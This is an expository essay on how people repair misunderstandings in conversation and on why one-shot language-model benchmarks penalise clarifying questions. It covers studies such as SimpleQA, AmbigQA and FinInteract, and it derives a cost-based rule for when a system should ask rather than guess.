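Laboratory puzzles are designed to cause trouble, so they are poor evidence of how often people need to ask in ordinary life. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) looked for repairs in video recordings of relaxed conversation among families and friends. The recordings covered twelve languages, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families. The researchers counted only repairs that the listener started by signalling a problem with what the other person had just said.

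In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled trouble understanding 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. The count leaves out misunderstandings that the listener didn't notice.

The listeners' signals fell into the same three types in all twelve languages. If a speaker asks "Who played Annie?", an open request would be "Huh?", which doesn't specify the problem. A restricted request, such as "Which film?", specifies the part that needs clarifying. A restricted offer, such as "The 1982 one?", proposes an answer that the speaker only has to confirm. On average, listeners used one of these types on its own in 92% of cases.

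Some classifications are finer than this one. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, which is about repair in Vietnamese, starts from an older list of five formats in English. One of these is repeating part of what the speaker said, as Barbara did with "Have a car?" Nearly half of the signals that Dingemanse and colleagues collected repeated some or all of the problem utterance.

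Dingemanse and colleagues argue that people choose the most specific type of signal they can. An open request such as "Huh?" is the easiest to say, but it usually makes the speaker repeat themselves. A restricted offer takes more words but leaves the speaker little to do except say "yeah". Across the languages, open requests averaged 3.7 written characters and restricted offers 13.0. The speakers' replies, measured relative to the utterance that had caused the trouble, got shorter as the signals became more specific, so the listener took on more of the work. On average, the signal and the reply together were no longer than the original utterance, which fits the principle of least collaborative effort.

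The claim is hard to test directly, because nobody can observe how specific a question a listener could have asked. The evidence comes from when people make open requests such as "Huh?" When nothing obvious had interfered with the listener's hearing or attention, the estimated chance that a signal was an open request was 39%. It was 78% with background noise and 76% if the listener had been busy with something else. Noise makes it more likely that the listener missed the words altogether, in which case "Huh?" is the most specific question she can honestly ask. If a first open request didn't solve the problem, the chance that the next request was also open fell to about 17%. The pattern supports the claim well, although 39% is a high rate of open requests from listeners with no obvious problem hearing or paying attention.

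In all these conversations, the other person was present and could reply at once. On a discussion site, a question may go unanswered because the person it was meant for has left. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* finds that users commonly start repairs but often leave them unfinished.

### Listeners who start from their own point of view

The tangram and Lego experiments mostly measured outcomes. Other psychologists have studied the first moments of understanding, and their findings are less favorable to grounding theory. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tracked people's eye movements as they followed instructions to move objects, some of which the speaker could not see.

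Suppose a speaker and a listener can both see two candles, and the listener can also see a third, smaller one that is hidden from the speaker. If the speaker asks for "the small candle", she must mean the smaller of the two she can see. In the two experiments in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, listeners looked at objects hidden from the speaker as if she might mean them, and had to use what they knew about what she could see to correct themselves. If they had relied on common ground from the start, they would not have considered the hidden objects.

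Keysar and his colleagues take this to mean that people start from their own point of view and use mutual knowledge only later, to fix errors. The mind might work this way to save effort. Tanenhaus notes in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing* that tracking what is shared and what is private might seem to take too much computation and memory to guide understanding as it happens. He calls the evidence that people act egocentrically "striking".

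Grounding theory doesn't require a listener's first glance to be right. The contribution model describes what two people have established by the time they move on, so a listener who briefly looks at the wrong candle and then picks up the right one has still understood. In Keysar and colleagues' own account, listeners use mutual knowledge to correct such errors. Their finding is much more damaging to the stronger claim that common ground limits what listeners consider in the first place.

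Researchers dispute even the early egocentric stage. Another experiment tracked comprehension as it happened and found that children of five and six were sensitive to common ground from the earliest stages of interpreting what they heard, which would be surprising if even adults had to begin egocentrically. However, adults in later versions of the hidden-object game made more errors when they had to interpret instructions from the speaker's perspective than when they had to apply an arbitrary rule. The safest reading is that people can use common ground early, but doing so takes effort and often fails.

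Some of these experiments also leave out conversation. In *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension*, participants heard recorded requests such as "Please give me the big cubic block", and the partner was a character drawn behind a shelf. This is a sensible way to time eye movements to particular words. But participants who wondered which block the character meant could not ask, so this kind of test can't show how well people do when they can check.

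If anything, egocentric listeners make checking more important. If a listener picks the wrong "small candle" without realising it, the speaker will find out only by watching what the listener picks up, as Clark and Krych's directors did with the blocks.

### Alignment without mutual belief

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod made a different objection in 2004. They argued that partners come to understand each other largely through priming, in which hearing a word or construction makes it come to mind more easily afterward. A matcher who hears "the ice skater" becomes more likely to use the phrase and to see the figure that way. As partners copy each other's words and sentence patterns, their ideas of what they are talking about also converge. Most of this happens automatically, and neither partner has to work out what the other believes.

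This could explain much of what happened with the tangrams. "The ice skater" might survive to the sixth round simply because both students had it in mind. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark argue instead that partners rely on the judgements of mutual understanding they have reached together. On their account, the phrase lasts because the matcher accepted it and both partners know that she did, but the transcripts would look much the same under either explanation.

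The simplest version of the alignment view has trouble explaining the overhearers' results. They heard "the ice skater" exactly as often as the matchers did, so if hearing the words were enough, they should have done as well. The view also has trouble with Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers, whose own repetitions should have primed them to be brief even when the listener had to stay silent. Pickering and Garrod have a fair answer, which is that alignment runs in both directions, whereas an overhearer only hears the words and a speaker with a silent listener only says them.

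That answer is a substantial concession, because it makes two-way exchange part of how alignment works. Pickering and Garrod also allow for repair when automatic alignment fails. Dingemanse and colleagues suggest that repair is one way people align, since so many requests for repair repeat the other person's words.

These experiments give good evidence that people understand each other better when the listener can respond, at least when they are discussing something unfamiliar or complicated. They don't show that partners form beliefs about each other's beliefs, as the grounding criterion requires, and the two sides still disagree about whether they do. Two students could put all twelve tangrams in order without such beliefs, by repeating whatever had worked in the last round and saying "uh" when it stopped working.

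## Why do one-shot benchmarks penalise asking a question?

In the tangram experiments, a matcher who said only "uh" got a better description of the figure. A language model that signals the same kind of trouble in a one-shot benchmark gets no reply and usually earns no points under the scoring rule, even when it has a good reason to ask.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point to a reply that matches the gold answer and 0 to any other reply. A guess with probability p of matching earns p points on average. A clarifying question contains no answer, so it earns 0. Any guess with p above 0 therefore has a higher expected score than a question.

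A model may know who played Annie in each of the three *Annie* films but not which film the gold answer refers to. Suppose it gives the 1982 film a probability of 0.5, the 1999 film 0.3 and the 2014 film 0.2. Answering "Aileen Quinn" then earns 0.5 points on average, "Alicia Morton" 0.3 and "Quvenzhané Wallis" 0.2. Asking "Which film?" earns 0, so even the least likely guess scores higher than the question. Over 100 such items, a model that always picks the most likely film would score about 50. A model that always asks would score 0, although it could give every user the right name one turn later. The one-shot score measures neither the burden of that extra turn nor its benefit.

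A model with information about only the 1982 film would also score about 50, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from a model that has information about all three films and guesses.

The calculation applies to replies that ask a question without giving an answer. The reply "Aileen Quinn, if you mean the 1982 film. Or did you have another one in mind?" does both, and a lenient grader would accept it whenever Quinn is the gold answer. The question in such a reply doesn't raise the score, but it need not lower it.

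### How a question differs from "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about admitting ignorance. They explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods by comparing them to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know", which scores zero.

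"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that if a grader gives every reply either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0, abstaining is never a model's best reply, whatever the model believes about which answers are correct. This is because some other reply must have a positive chance of scoring 1. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric may still rank that reply below an answer containing a falsehood.

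Kalai and colleagues include requests for clarification among the replies that get no credit, and their proof covers them because a one-shot grader gives "Which film?" the same zero as an abstention. But the two replies have different causes. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for a birthday lacks a fact that the user can't supply, because the user is asking for it. When a model asks "Which film?", it may be able to name all three actresses and lack only a fact about the user. An abstention is also complete when it is graded, while most of a question's value comes from the exchange that follows.

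The paper acknowledges that its definition of an error doesn't cover this kind of case. Its example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nobody can tell from the prompt and reply alone that the user meant landlines.

For the same reason, the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose helps abstentions more than questions. They would tell the model in the prompt that a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated level of confidence. An answer then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). "Aileen Quinn", with p at 0.5, now scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so guessing scores worse than abstaining. But "Which film?" scores at most 0,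 the same as "I don't know", so the model has no reason to ask, even though a reply from the user would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to nearly 1.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a well-known test of 4,326 short factual questions with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of the questions unattempted and GPT-4o only 1%. GPT-4o got more right (38.2% against 28.9%) but also far more wrong (60.8% against 36.1%). A plain accuracy score would show GPT-4o's lead but not its higher rate of wrong answers.

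A language model grades the replies, following written instructions. For a question about Barack Obama's children, the instructions list both "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" and "I don't know" as not attempted. Asking which Obama would be silly there, but a sensible clarifying question would get the same grade. A reply that lists the possibilities can get a worse grade, because the instructions count a reply as incorrect if any part of it contradicts the gold answer. A grader might apply that rule to a reply that names all three Annies.

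SimpleQA then combines the three counts into one figure, called an F-score:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Wei and colleagues warn that this always rewards a guess that is more than 50% likely to be right, but it can also reward less likely guesses. One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above roughly half the F-score so far. For GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, the threshold is about 19%, so even guessing "Quvenzhané Wallis" at 0.2 would raise the expected score.

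Researchers still use this scheme. *Cortex* (2026) keeps the three grades and groups replies too vague to make a factual claim with the refusals. *Thomson* (2026) includes a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions among its tests and describes abstention under the F-score as "neither free nor fatal". The same is true of a clarifying question, because the scheme grades it as an abstention whether or not it was a good question.

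### Three design choices behind the penalty

Benchmark designers usually store one gold answer per item, so a model that interprets an ambiguous question differently can be marked wrong. For example, Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, includes "Who is the richest club in the championship?", with Manchester City as the gold answer. GPT-4o answered Leicester City and got no credit. The paper *Who is the richest club in the championship?* points out that the question doesn't specify which championship, what "richest" means or which date. GPT-4o may have interpreted "the championship" as the second tier of English football, which is called the Championship.

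One-shot benchmarks also have nobody to answer a question. This is the most direct cause of the zero, because a question would still score nothing even if the gold answer recorded exactly what a real user had wanted.

Finally, annotators usually see only the prompt. Someone writing a gold answer to "Who played Annie?" knows nothing about the person asking, so she will probably pick the film she knows best. People who choose the better of two replies, for many benchmarks and for the preference labels used in training, have the same problem. They don't know what the user meant, so they can't tell whether "Aileen Quinn" or "Which film?" would have been more useful. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) warns that judgements of replies to underspecified queries can be arbitrary for this reason. It proposes showing the judge some follow-up questions with the user's answers, but the tested model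 still cannot ask for this information.

### Several gold answers and still no reply

AmbigQA, with its separate gold answer for every reading, shows what happens when designers change only the first of these choices. The simplest score that Min and colleagues use combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the gold answers that the model found:

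F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose AmbigQA's gold answers to "Who played Annie?" are the three film actresses. "Aileen Quinn" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5. Two correct names score 0.8 and all three score 1. A single guess is safer than when only one name was accepted, because any of the three now scores 0.5. Asking "Which film?" still scores 0, so AmbigQA keeps the penalty for asking.

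The fuller version of the score also measures how well the model rewrites the question for each answer, for example as "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" A clarifying question such as "Do you mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film?" makes the same distinctions but gets no credit for them, because a rewrite counts only when it comes with a correct answer.

AmbigQA's annotators knew nothing about the person who had typed a question, so they listed what anybody might have meant by it. Listing every meaning was hard. Before other workers reviewed and combined the lists, two annotators' lists for the same question matched with an average F1 of only 60.8%. A model can therefore lose points for omitting a reading that the original user would never have wanted, or that one annotator missed and another found.

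*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) changed the task so that the system asks a clarifying question before it answers. Its dataset pairs 5,653 ambiguous questions with clarifying questions, which a language model drafted and people corrected where necessary. The user's reply picks out one reading, so a good clarifying question improves the answer instead of replacing it.

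### The same answers graded twice

The choice of gold answer can greatly change a model's score. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 173 questions, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese, about the finances of 61 companies. Each question has two readings with different answers, both of which appear in official filings. The "intended" reading is the hidden intent, and the "default" reading is the one a non-expert would supposedly assume.

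The main example is "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" The intended answer is $46.75 billion, for the whole company in 2023. The default answer is $62.87 billion, for the Family of Apps segment, which includes Facebook and Instagram. The company total is lower because Meta's other segment lost money. In 94 items, as with Meta, the main ambiguity is which part of a company the question covers. In another 63, it is how a financial measure is defined. For instance, Workday's operating income grew by 126.8% under standard accounting rules and by 26% on an adjusted basis.

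Wang and colleagues tested models under several conditions. In one, a model could search for a passage from the filings but could not ask questions. In another, it could also ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user, played by GPT-5 with access to the intended reading. In a third, the model received the intended reading and a passage containing both figures. The researchers also graded answers from the first two conditions against the default reading.

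| Model | Search only, graded by default reading | Search only, graded by intended reading | Search and questions, default | Search and questions, intended | Reading and passage supplied, intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 6.4% | 12.1% | 20.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 12.1% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

With search alone, GPT-4o's answers scored 37.0% when graded against the default readings and 12.1% when the same answers were graded against the intended ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a conventional benchmark would overstate GPT-4o's competence by a factor of 3.1. But the lower score doesn't measure competence either, because a model that can't ask has no way to learn the intended reading, and its score depends on which reading it happens to choose.

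The factor of 3.1 also depends on the assumption that a conventional benchmark would always store the default answer. To check this, the researchers showed five annotators each question and its passage, without the hidden context, and asked what they would record as the gold answer. The annotators chose the default reading 66% of the time and the intended one 34%. If a benchmark stored answers in those proportions, and GPT-4o did equally well on both groups of items, it would score about 28.5%, still 2.4 times its score for the intended reading.

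The annotators were unanimous on 93% of the items, and they reported noticing a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases. Benchmark designers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that a question is clear. Here, people who saw only the question and the passage agreed because they had all made the same assumption.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect outside finance, using 200 AmbigQA questions. GPT-4o scored 84.0% when any accepted reading counted and 39.0% when only one chosen reading did. The first score had to be at least as high as the second, because any answer that fits the chosen reading is also an accepted answer. But the 45-point gap shows how often a reply can be correct under some reading and wrong for a particular user.

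### What happened when models could ask

GPT-5's score on the intended readings rose from 6.4% to 20.2% when it could ask questions. For eleven of the sixteen models tested, though, adding questions to search left accuracy the same or lowered it. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model that could ask, 44% on a sample of 50 items, but it scored 46% with search alone.

The models that gained nothing often asked many questions. GPT-4o asked at least one on 99% of the items. In 87% of its errors, it ended with a non-committal reply, such as a request for the exact period, after the simulated user had already answered. Requiring models to ask four questions before answering made results worse, and GPT-5's score fell to 1.5%. So models can benefit from asking questions when a benchmark provides replies, but only if they use those replies.

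Asking more selectively looks promising. On 50 items, GPT-5's score rose from 34% to 46% when it was instructed to list what was unclear, ask about those points and answer only once it had settled them. The researchers didn't test the three steps separately, so the gain may have come as much from better answering as from better questions. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of well-aimed questions. On 51 held-out items, its rate of asking about the right kind of ambiguity rose from 25% to 69%.

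### Limits of the FinInteract evidence

FinInteract's design makes guessing look worse than it would be with ordinary users. Before accepting an item, the researchers had models answer it ten times without the hidden context, and rejected it if two or more trials produced both the intended answer and the intended reading. This filter removed only 1.5% of the items that reached it. The pairing of readings probably matters more, because GPT-5 wrote each item so that the hidden intent would differ from its prediction of what a non-expert would assume. This is like testing "Who played Annie?" only on users who don't mean the 1982 film, when half of real users do. It's a reasonable way to test whether a model can discover an unusual intention, but it can't measure how often guessing fails in practice.

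The default readings are sometimes doubtful. Many people who ask about Meta's operating income would assume the company total, which FinInteract treats as the hidden intent. A conventional benchmark would probably store that total, $46.75 billion, as the answer, so the re-grading wouldn't overstate anything for that item. Annotators preferred the intended reading about a third of the time, which suggests that such cases aren't rare.

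FinInteract also makes asking harder by allowing only yes-or-no questions. A person would naturally ask, "The whole company or just the apps?", but a model can't. The median item has four plausible readings, so it can take two questions to narrow them to one. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a more flexible simulated user on 50 items and it still got none right, so the restriction doesn't explain that model's failure. They report no such check for the other models.

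The results for people suggest that the format itself is difficult. Two annotators with financial training each saw a question and a passage containing both figures, and could ask one yes-or-no question. They chose the intended answer 30% of the time. In a separate study, the five annotators who could ask nothing chose it 34% of the time. Both groups did worse than they would have by picking one of the two figures at random. Comparing the two studies is rough, but it gives no sign that asking one question helped.

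The gap between GPT-5's scores of 20.2% and 95.4% has several causes. In the higher-scoring condition, the model received both the passage and the reading, and did not have to search, ask or decide when to stop. The passage matters a good deal, because two open models that received the reading without it scored about 0%. GPT-5 could usually pick the right figure once it had everything it needed, but the gap doesn't show how much of the difficulty lay in asking.

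FinInteract has two further limits as a test of good judgement in asking questions. Every item is ambiguous, so a model never loses points for asking about something that was already clear. GPT-5 also wrote the items, helped filter them and played the user, and it was one of the models tested.

### When a one-shot test is fair

One-shot tests are simpler to run because they need one reply and one grading step per item, while a FinInteract item can run to ten rounds with a second model playing the user. They are also easier to reproduce because their results don't depend on a simulated user. On a sample of 50 FinInteract items, accuracy was 34%, 28% or 26% depending on which of three simulated users answered the questions.

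Penalising a clarifying question is fair if the benchmark's questions are clear. SimpleQA's writers could not simply ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met. They had to ask "which city" or "which company", and they had to write "what year" instead of "when". A question about Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. A second person then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept it only if the two answers matched. Under these rules, "Who played Annie?" would have become something like "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?", and a model that replied "Which film?" would deserve no credit.

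This care largely worked. A third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues traced 28 of these to a fault in the question or its gold answer, and the rest to mistakes by the grader or the person. They estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Ambiguity was one of the most common problems. For example, one question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying.

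Other benchmarks may be much less clear. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* used a language model to classify questions from four popular collections, and the model labelled between 15.9% (in TriviaQA) and 53.4% (in FRAMES) of each collection as underspecified. These figures are rough because the model was right only 71% of the time on one set of labelled questions and 77% on another. With that error rate, it could flag 15.9% of a collection even if every question in it were clear.

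The paper's second experiment is better evidence. A language model rewrote the flagged questions to remove the ambiguity, while the gold answers stayed the same. GPT-4o's score on the Natural Questions items rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and scores rose for both tested models on every collection except TriviaQA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell slightly. The rewriting model had seen the gold answers, so some rewrites may have contained hints. The researchers found little overlap in wording between the new questions and the answers, but a question can hint at an answer without repeating its words. The gain is therefore an upper limit on how much of the failure was due to unclear questions, as the researchers acknowledge.

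Some flagged items contain factual errors, a worse problem than ambiguity. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride", and its gold answer is Mendelssohn. These are two different pieces, and Wagner wrote the second. Gemini answered "Richard Wagner" and got no credit. A model that asked which piece the question meant would also have got no credit, even though it had spotted the mistake.

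A one-shot test made up only of clear, complete questions can't show how a model handles an unclear request. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, for example, removing a limit on scope or a precise technical term usually did more harm than removing a user's preference.

A one-shot benchmark discourages asking more when more of its questions are ambiguous. If a model asks about every ambiguous question instead of guessing, its accuracy falls by the share of such questions multiplied by the chance that a guess would have matched the benchmark's answer. If that chance is one half and 3% of the questions are ambiguous, the model loses 1.5 percentage points, which could still change its place in a close ranking. If half of the questions are ambiguous, as Min and colleagues found for Google searches, it loses 25 points.

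## When is asking better than guessing?

In a one-shot benchmark, a guess with any chance of matching the gold answer has a higher expected score than a question. In a real conversation the user can reply, so a question may lead to the right answer one turn later. A short calculation shows when the extra turn is worth the nuisance.

### A rule for asking

Give a right answer a value of 1 and a wrong answer a value of −L, where L is the loss it causes. Let p be the chance that the system's best guess is right. Guessing is then worth, on average,

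p − (1 − p)L

Let q be the chance that the system will be right once the user has replied, and let c be the cost of the exchange. Asking is worth

q − (1 − q)L − c

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves (q − p) + (q − p)L − c. Asking is therefore better when

(q − p)(1 + L) > c

A right answer is worth 1 + L more than a wrong one. The rule multiplies this difference by how much the reply would raise the chance of a right answer, then compares the result with the time and effort of getting the reply.

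Suppose q is 0.95, because the system occasionally gets the answer wrong even after a reply, and c is 0.1, so an extra turn uses up a tenth of the value of a right answer.

| p | L | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Guess |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Ask |

The top row fits "Who played Annie?" when the system knows all three films and gives the 1982 one a probability of one half. In the middle row, something said earlier has made the 1982 film much more likely, and a reply would add only five percentage points. A reply would add the same five points in the bottom row, but there a wrong name does four times as much harm as a right one does good. When p is 0.9, asking becomes better than guessing once L exceeds 1.

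The middle row also shows the problem with always asking. Guessing would give 90 out of 100 users the right name, and asking all of them raises that to 95. The system therefore interrupts users 20 times for each extra right answer, compared with about twice in the top row.

The rule applies again after each reply. Suppose one answer has brought the chance of being right to 0.95, and another question could raise it only to 0.99. When L is 0, the second question gains 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the system should stop. A question also doesn't help if the system can't use the reply. For most of the models in FinInteract, q was on average no higher than p, so asking would not have helped even with no penalty.

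### Stakes and effort

The loss L has the same role as "well enough for current purposes" in grounding theory. L is close to 0 for a user who is idly curious, but may be 4 or more for one who is having the name engraved on a trophy. If one user in ten is ordering a trophy and the rest are curious, the average L is 0.4. At p = 0.9 the gain from asking is then 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07, which is less than 0.1, so a system that uses the average will guess, which is right for the group as a whole but bad for the user ordering the trophy.

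The cost c corresponds to collaborative effort, so it must include the user's effort as well as the system's. A language model can ask "Which film?" with almost no effort, but a user who has forgotten the year may find the question hard to answer. The interaction cost in RegretBench, the benchmark from *One More Turn, Less Regret*, counts the assistant's words but not the user's, so it is an incomplete measure of c.

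Traum's formula for the usefulness of a grounding act, importance times improvement divided by cost, has the same form as the rule. If importance is 1 + L and improvement is q − p, the rule is to ask when Traum's figure is greater than 1. But Traum's improvement is in how well the pair have grounded the content, while the rule counts only right answers. Under the rule, a lucky guess still scores the full 1 even if it leaves the user unaware of which film the system had in mind.

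### Horvitz's two thresholds

The idea of weighing the benefit of a question against the bother to the user is older than language models. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used it in LookOut, an assistant that ran alongside the email program Outlook. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued that software unsure what a user wants should be able to ask, "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly."

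When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz trained the estimator on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 0.3 if they want one and 1 if they don't, and asking is worth 0.8 if they want one and 0.7 if they don't. If we weight these values by the probability that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing is best when that probability is below about 38%, asking is best between 38% and 78%, and acting is best above that. Horvitz's general result is that there are typically two such thresholds, with asking best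 between them.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should need more confidence before acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold for action falls. Horvitz also found that timing matters. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and this time increased with the message's length before levelling off. LookOut used such data to wait until the user had probably finished reading before offering help.

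Someone who types "Who played Annie?" into a chatbot has already asked for something, so doing nothing is rarely sensible and only the upper threshold matters. In the notation above, the system should ask when p is below q − c/(1 + L). With the earlier numbers, that threshold is 0.85 when L is 0 and 0.93 when L is 4.

LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves, which is one way to accommodate people who dislike interruptions. Horvitz's paper describes a design and some timing data, so it supports this way of framing the decision better than it supports any particular value of c. Horvitz and his colleague Tim Paek later applied models of users' goals to clarification in spoken-language systems, in work published in 2001.

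### Choosing which requests to clarify

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, studied the same trade-off in language models, although they don't cite Horvitz. They reject treating ambiguity as a yes-or-no property that determines whether a system should ask. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it hardly ever does, and a system that checked every time would be tiresome.

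They limit how many questions the system can ask, rather than assigning a penalty to each one. The system may ask about, say, 10% of the requests, and has to choose the ones where a reply would help most. This amounts to ranking requests by q − p and asking about those at the top, which gives the same choices as the rule would if c and L were the same for every request.

To choose well between asking and guessing, a model has to distinguish uncertainty about what the user means from uncertainty about the answer, because the user's reply helps only with the first. If someone asks "Who won the US Open?", a model might say "Novak Djokovic" when the user meant the women's singles, which Coco Gauff won. Asking "Which event?" prevents that mistake if the model knows who won the women's title.

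Zhang and Choi tested this on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, English sentences to be translated into French, and pairs of sentences where the model had to say whether one followed from the other. To keep badly worded questions from affecting the results, they gave GPT-3.5 the possible readings and had it write each clarifying question and the user's reply. They tested GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, all several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

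The scores are useful as measured values of p and q. When each AmbigQA question was given the reading that one of the original annotators had apparently chosen, GPT-3 answered 51.8% correctly without clarification and 61.8% with it. Taking L as 0, asking for clarification every time would have been worthwhile only if each request reduced the value of the exchange by less than 0.10. When every possible reading counted equally, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%, and the threshold was 0.18. A test that treats all readings as equally likely can therefore make asking look nearly twice as valuable as it is when some readings are much more common.

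Even a perfect clarifying question can hurt the performance of a model that can't do the task. Clarification raised GPT-3's translation score from 50.0% to 85.8% but lowered the larger Llama 2 model's score from 50.0% to 40.9%, which Zhang and Choi attribute to that model's weak French.

To pick the requests worth clarifying, they devised a method called Intent-Sim. The model writes a clarifying question and then plays the user, producing ten replies. A second program groups the replies that mean the same thing. In one example the question is how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the clarifying question is whether the user means awards won or nominations. Simulated users meant awards won in 80% of replies and nominations in 20%. Intent-Sim then calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how evenly spread they are:

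H = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

With base-2 logarithms, the Houston question scores 0.72. A sentence with the word "trunk", where the replies split 60 to 40 between a car's boot and a storage chest, scores 0.97, so the budget should go to it first. If all ten replies agreed, the score would be 0.

Zhang and Choi compared Intent-Sim, which measures the spread of simulated replies, with three simpler methods across six combinations of model and task. One used the probability of the model's first answer, another asked the model whether it needed a follow-up question, and the third measured the spread of the model's answers. Clarifying a random 10% of requests would give 10% of the improvement available from clarifying all of them. When the methods chose which 10% to clarify, Intent-Sim gave about 14% on average, the spread of answers 13%, and the other two methods about 7% each.

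Intent-Sim's small advantage nearly disappears with a budget of 30%, where its average of about 31% is hardly better than chance. Zhang and Choi explain that ten replies give only a coarse score, so many requests tie, and they argue that small budgets matter more in practice. In the abstract of the 2023 preprint of *Clarify When Necessary*, they said that Intent-Sim could double the gain from random selection with a 10% budget. Only one of the six combinations reaches that level, and the 2025 abstract omits the claim.

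### What the particular system knows

Whether to ask can depend on what the system knows, even when the user and the request are the same. Suppose a system knows the cast of only the 2014 *Annie*. If it asks "Which film?" and the user says "The 1982 one", it still can't give a name, so q equals p. A system that knows all three casts can answer after the same reply.

Tang and colleagues turn their distinction between world ambiguity and model ambiguity into a simple policy. If a model can't reliably answer any reading of a question correctly, it should say that it doesn't know. If it can do so for only one reading, it should answer, and if it can for two or more, it should ask.

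Applying this policy requires a way to measure a model's knowledge, and Tang and colleagues propose a method called CircleClar. It prompts the model several times for every plausible answer to the original question. For each answer, the model writes a version of the question that should lead to it. For "Alicia Morton", this could be "Who played Annie in the 1999 film?" The model then answers the new question repeatedly, and CircleClar keeps "Alicia Morton" only if the model gives that name often enough, which tends to filter out invented answers.

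CircleClar did best overall, across four models, at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining. Simply describing the policy in a prompt gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when necessary. Most rival methods for detecting ambiguity, including Intent-Sim, did little better than chance at telling whether a model had two or more answers available. They had looked better in earlier work, which tested them on detecting ambiguity in the question itself.

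The policy counts readings without weighing how likely they are, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that knew who the mayor of each Boston was would therefore ask which city the user meant, whereas the decision rule, which does weigh likelihood, would have it guess the one in Massachusetts.

The policy also goes wrong when mistakes carry a large penalty and the model knows that it is missing something. A system might know only the 2014 cast, be aware that other films exist, and have a user who wants to engrave the name on a trophy. If 20% of users mean the 2014 film and L is 4, answering "Quvenzhané Wallis" is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. If the system instead asks first and tells anyone who meant another film that it doesn't know, and admitting ignorance is worth 0, the exchange is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Asking helps here because it prevents a wrong answer, even though it never leads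 to a new one. Tang and colleagues set aside readings that a model can recognise but not answer, and leave the difference between recognising and answering for later work.

### Stating an assumption or listing the readings

Instead of asking or guessing silently, a system can guess and state its assumption. If a user asks who played Annie, it can answer, "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn." A user who meant the 1999 film can then say so and get the right name on the next turn, no later than if the system had asked. A user who meant the 1982 film needs no extra turn.

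Invented but plausible figures show how much this matters. Suppose the system knows the answer under every reading, and users notice a wrong assumption nine times out of ten. The extra words lower a reply's value to the user by 0.01, and having to correct a wrong assumption or answer a question lowers it by 0.1. The table gives the average shortfall from an ideal reply, which would be right at once and lose no value.

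| Situation | Silent guess | Stated assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, L = 0 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| p = 0.9, L = 0 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| p = 0.9, L = 4 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
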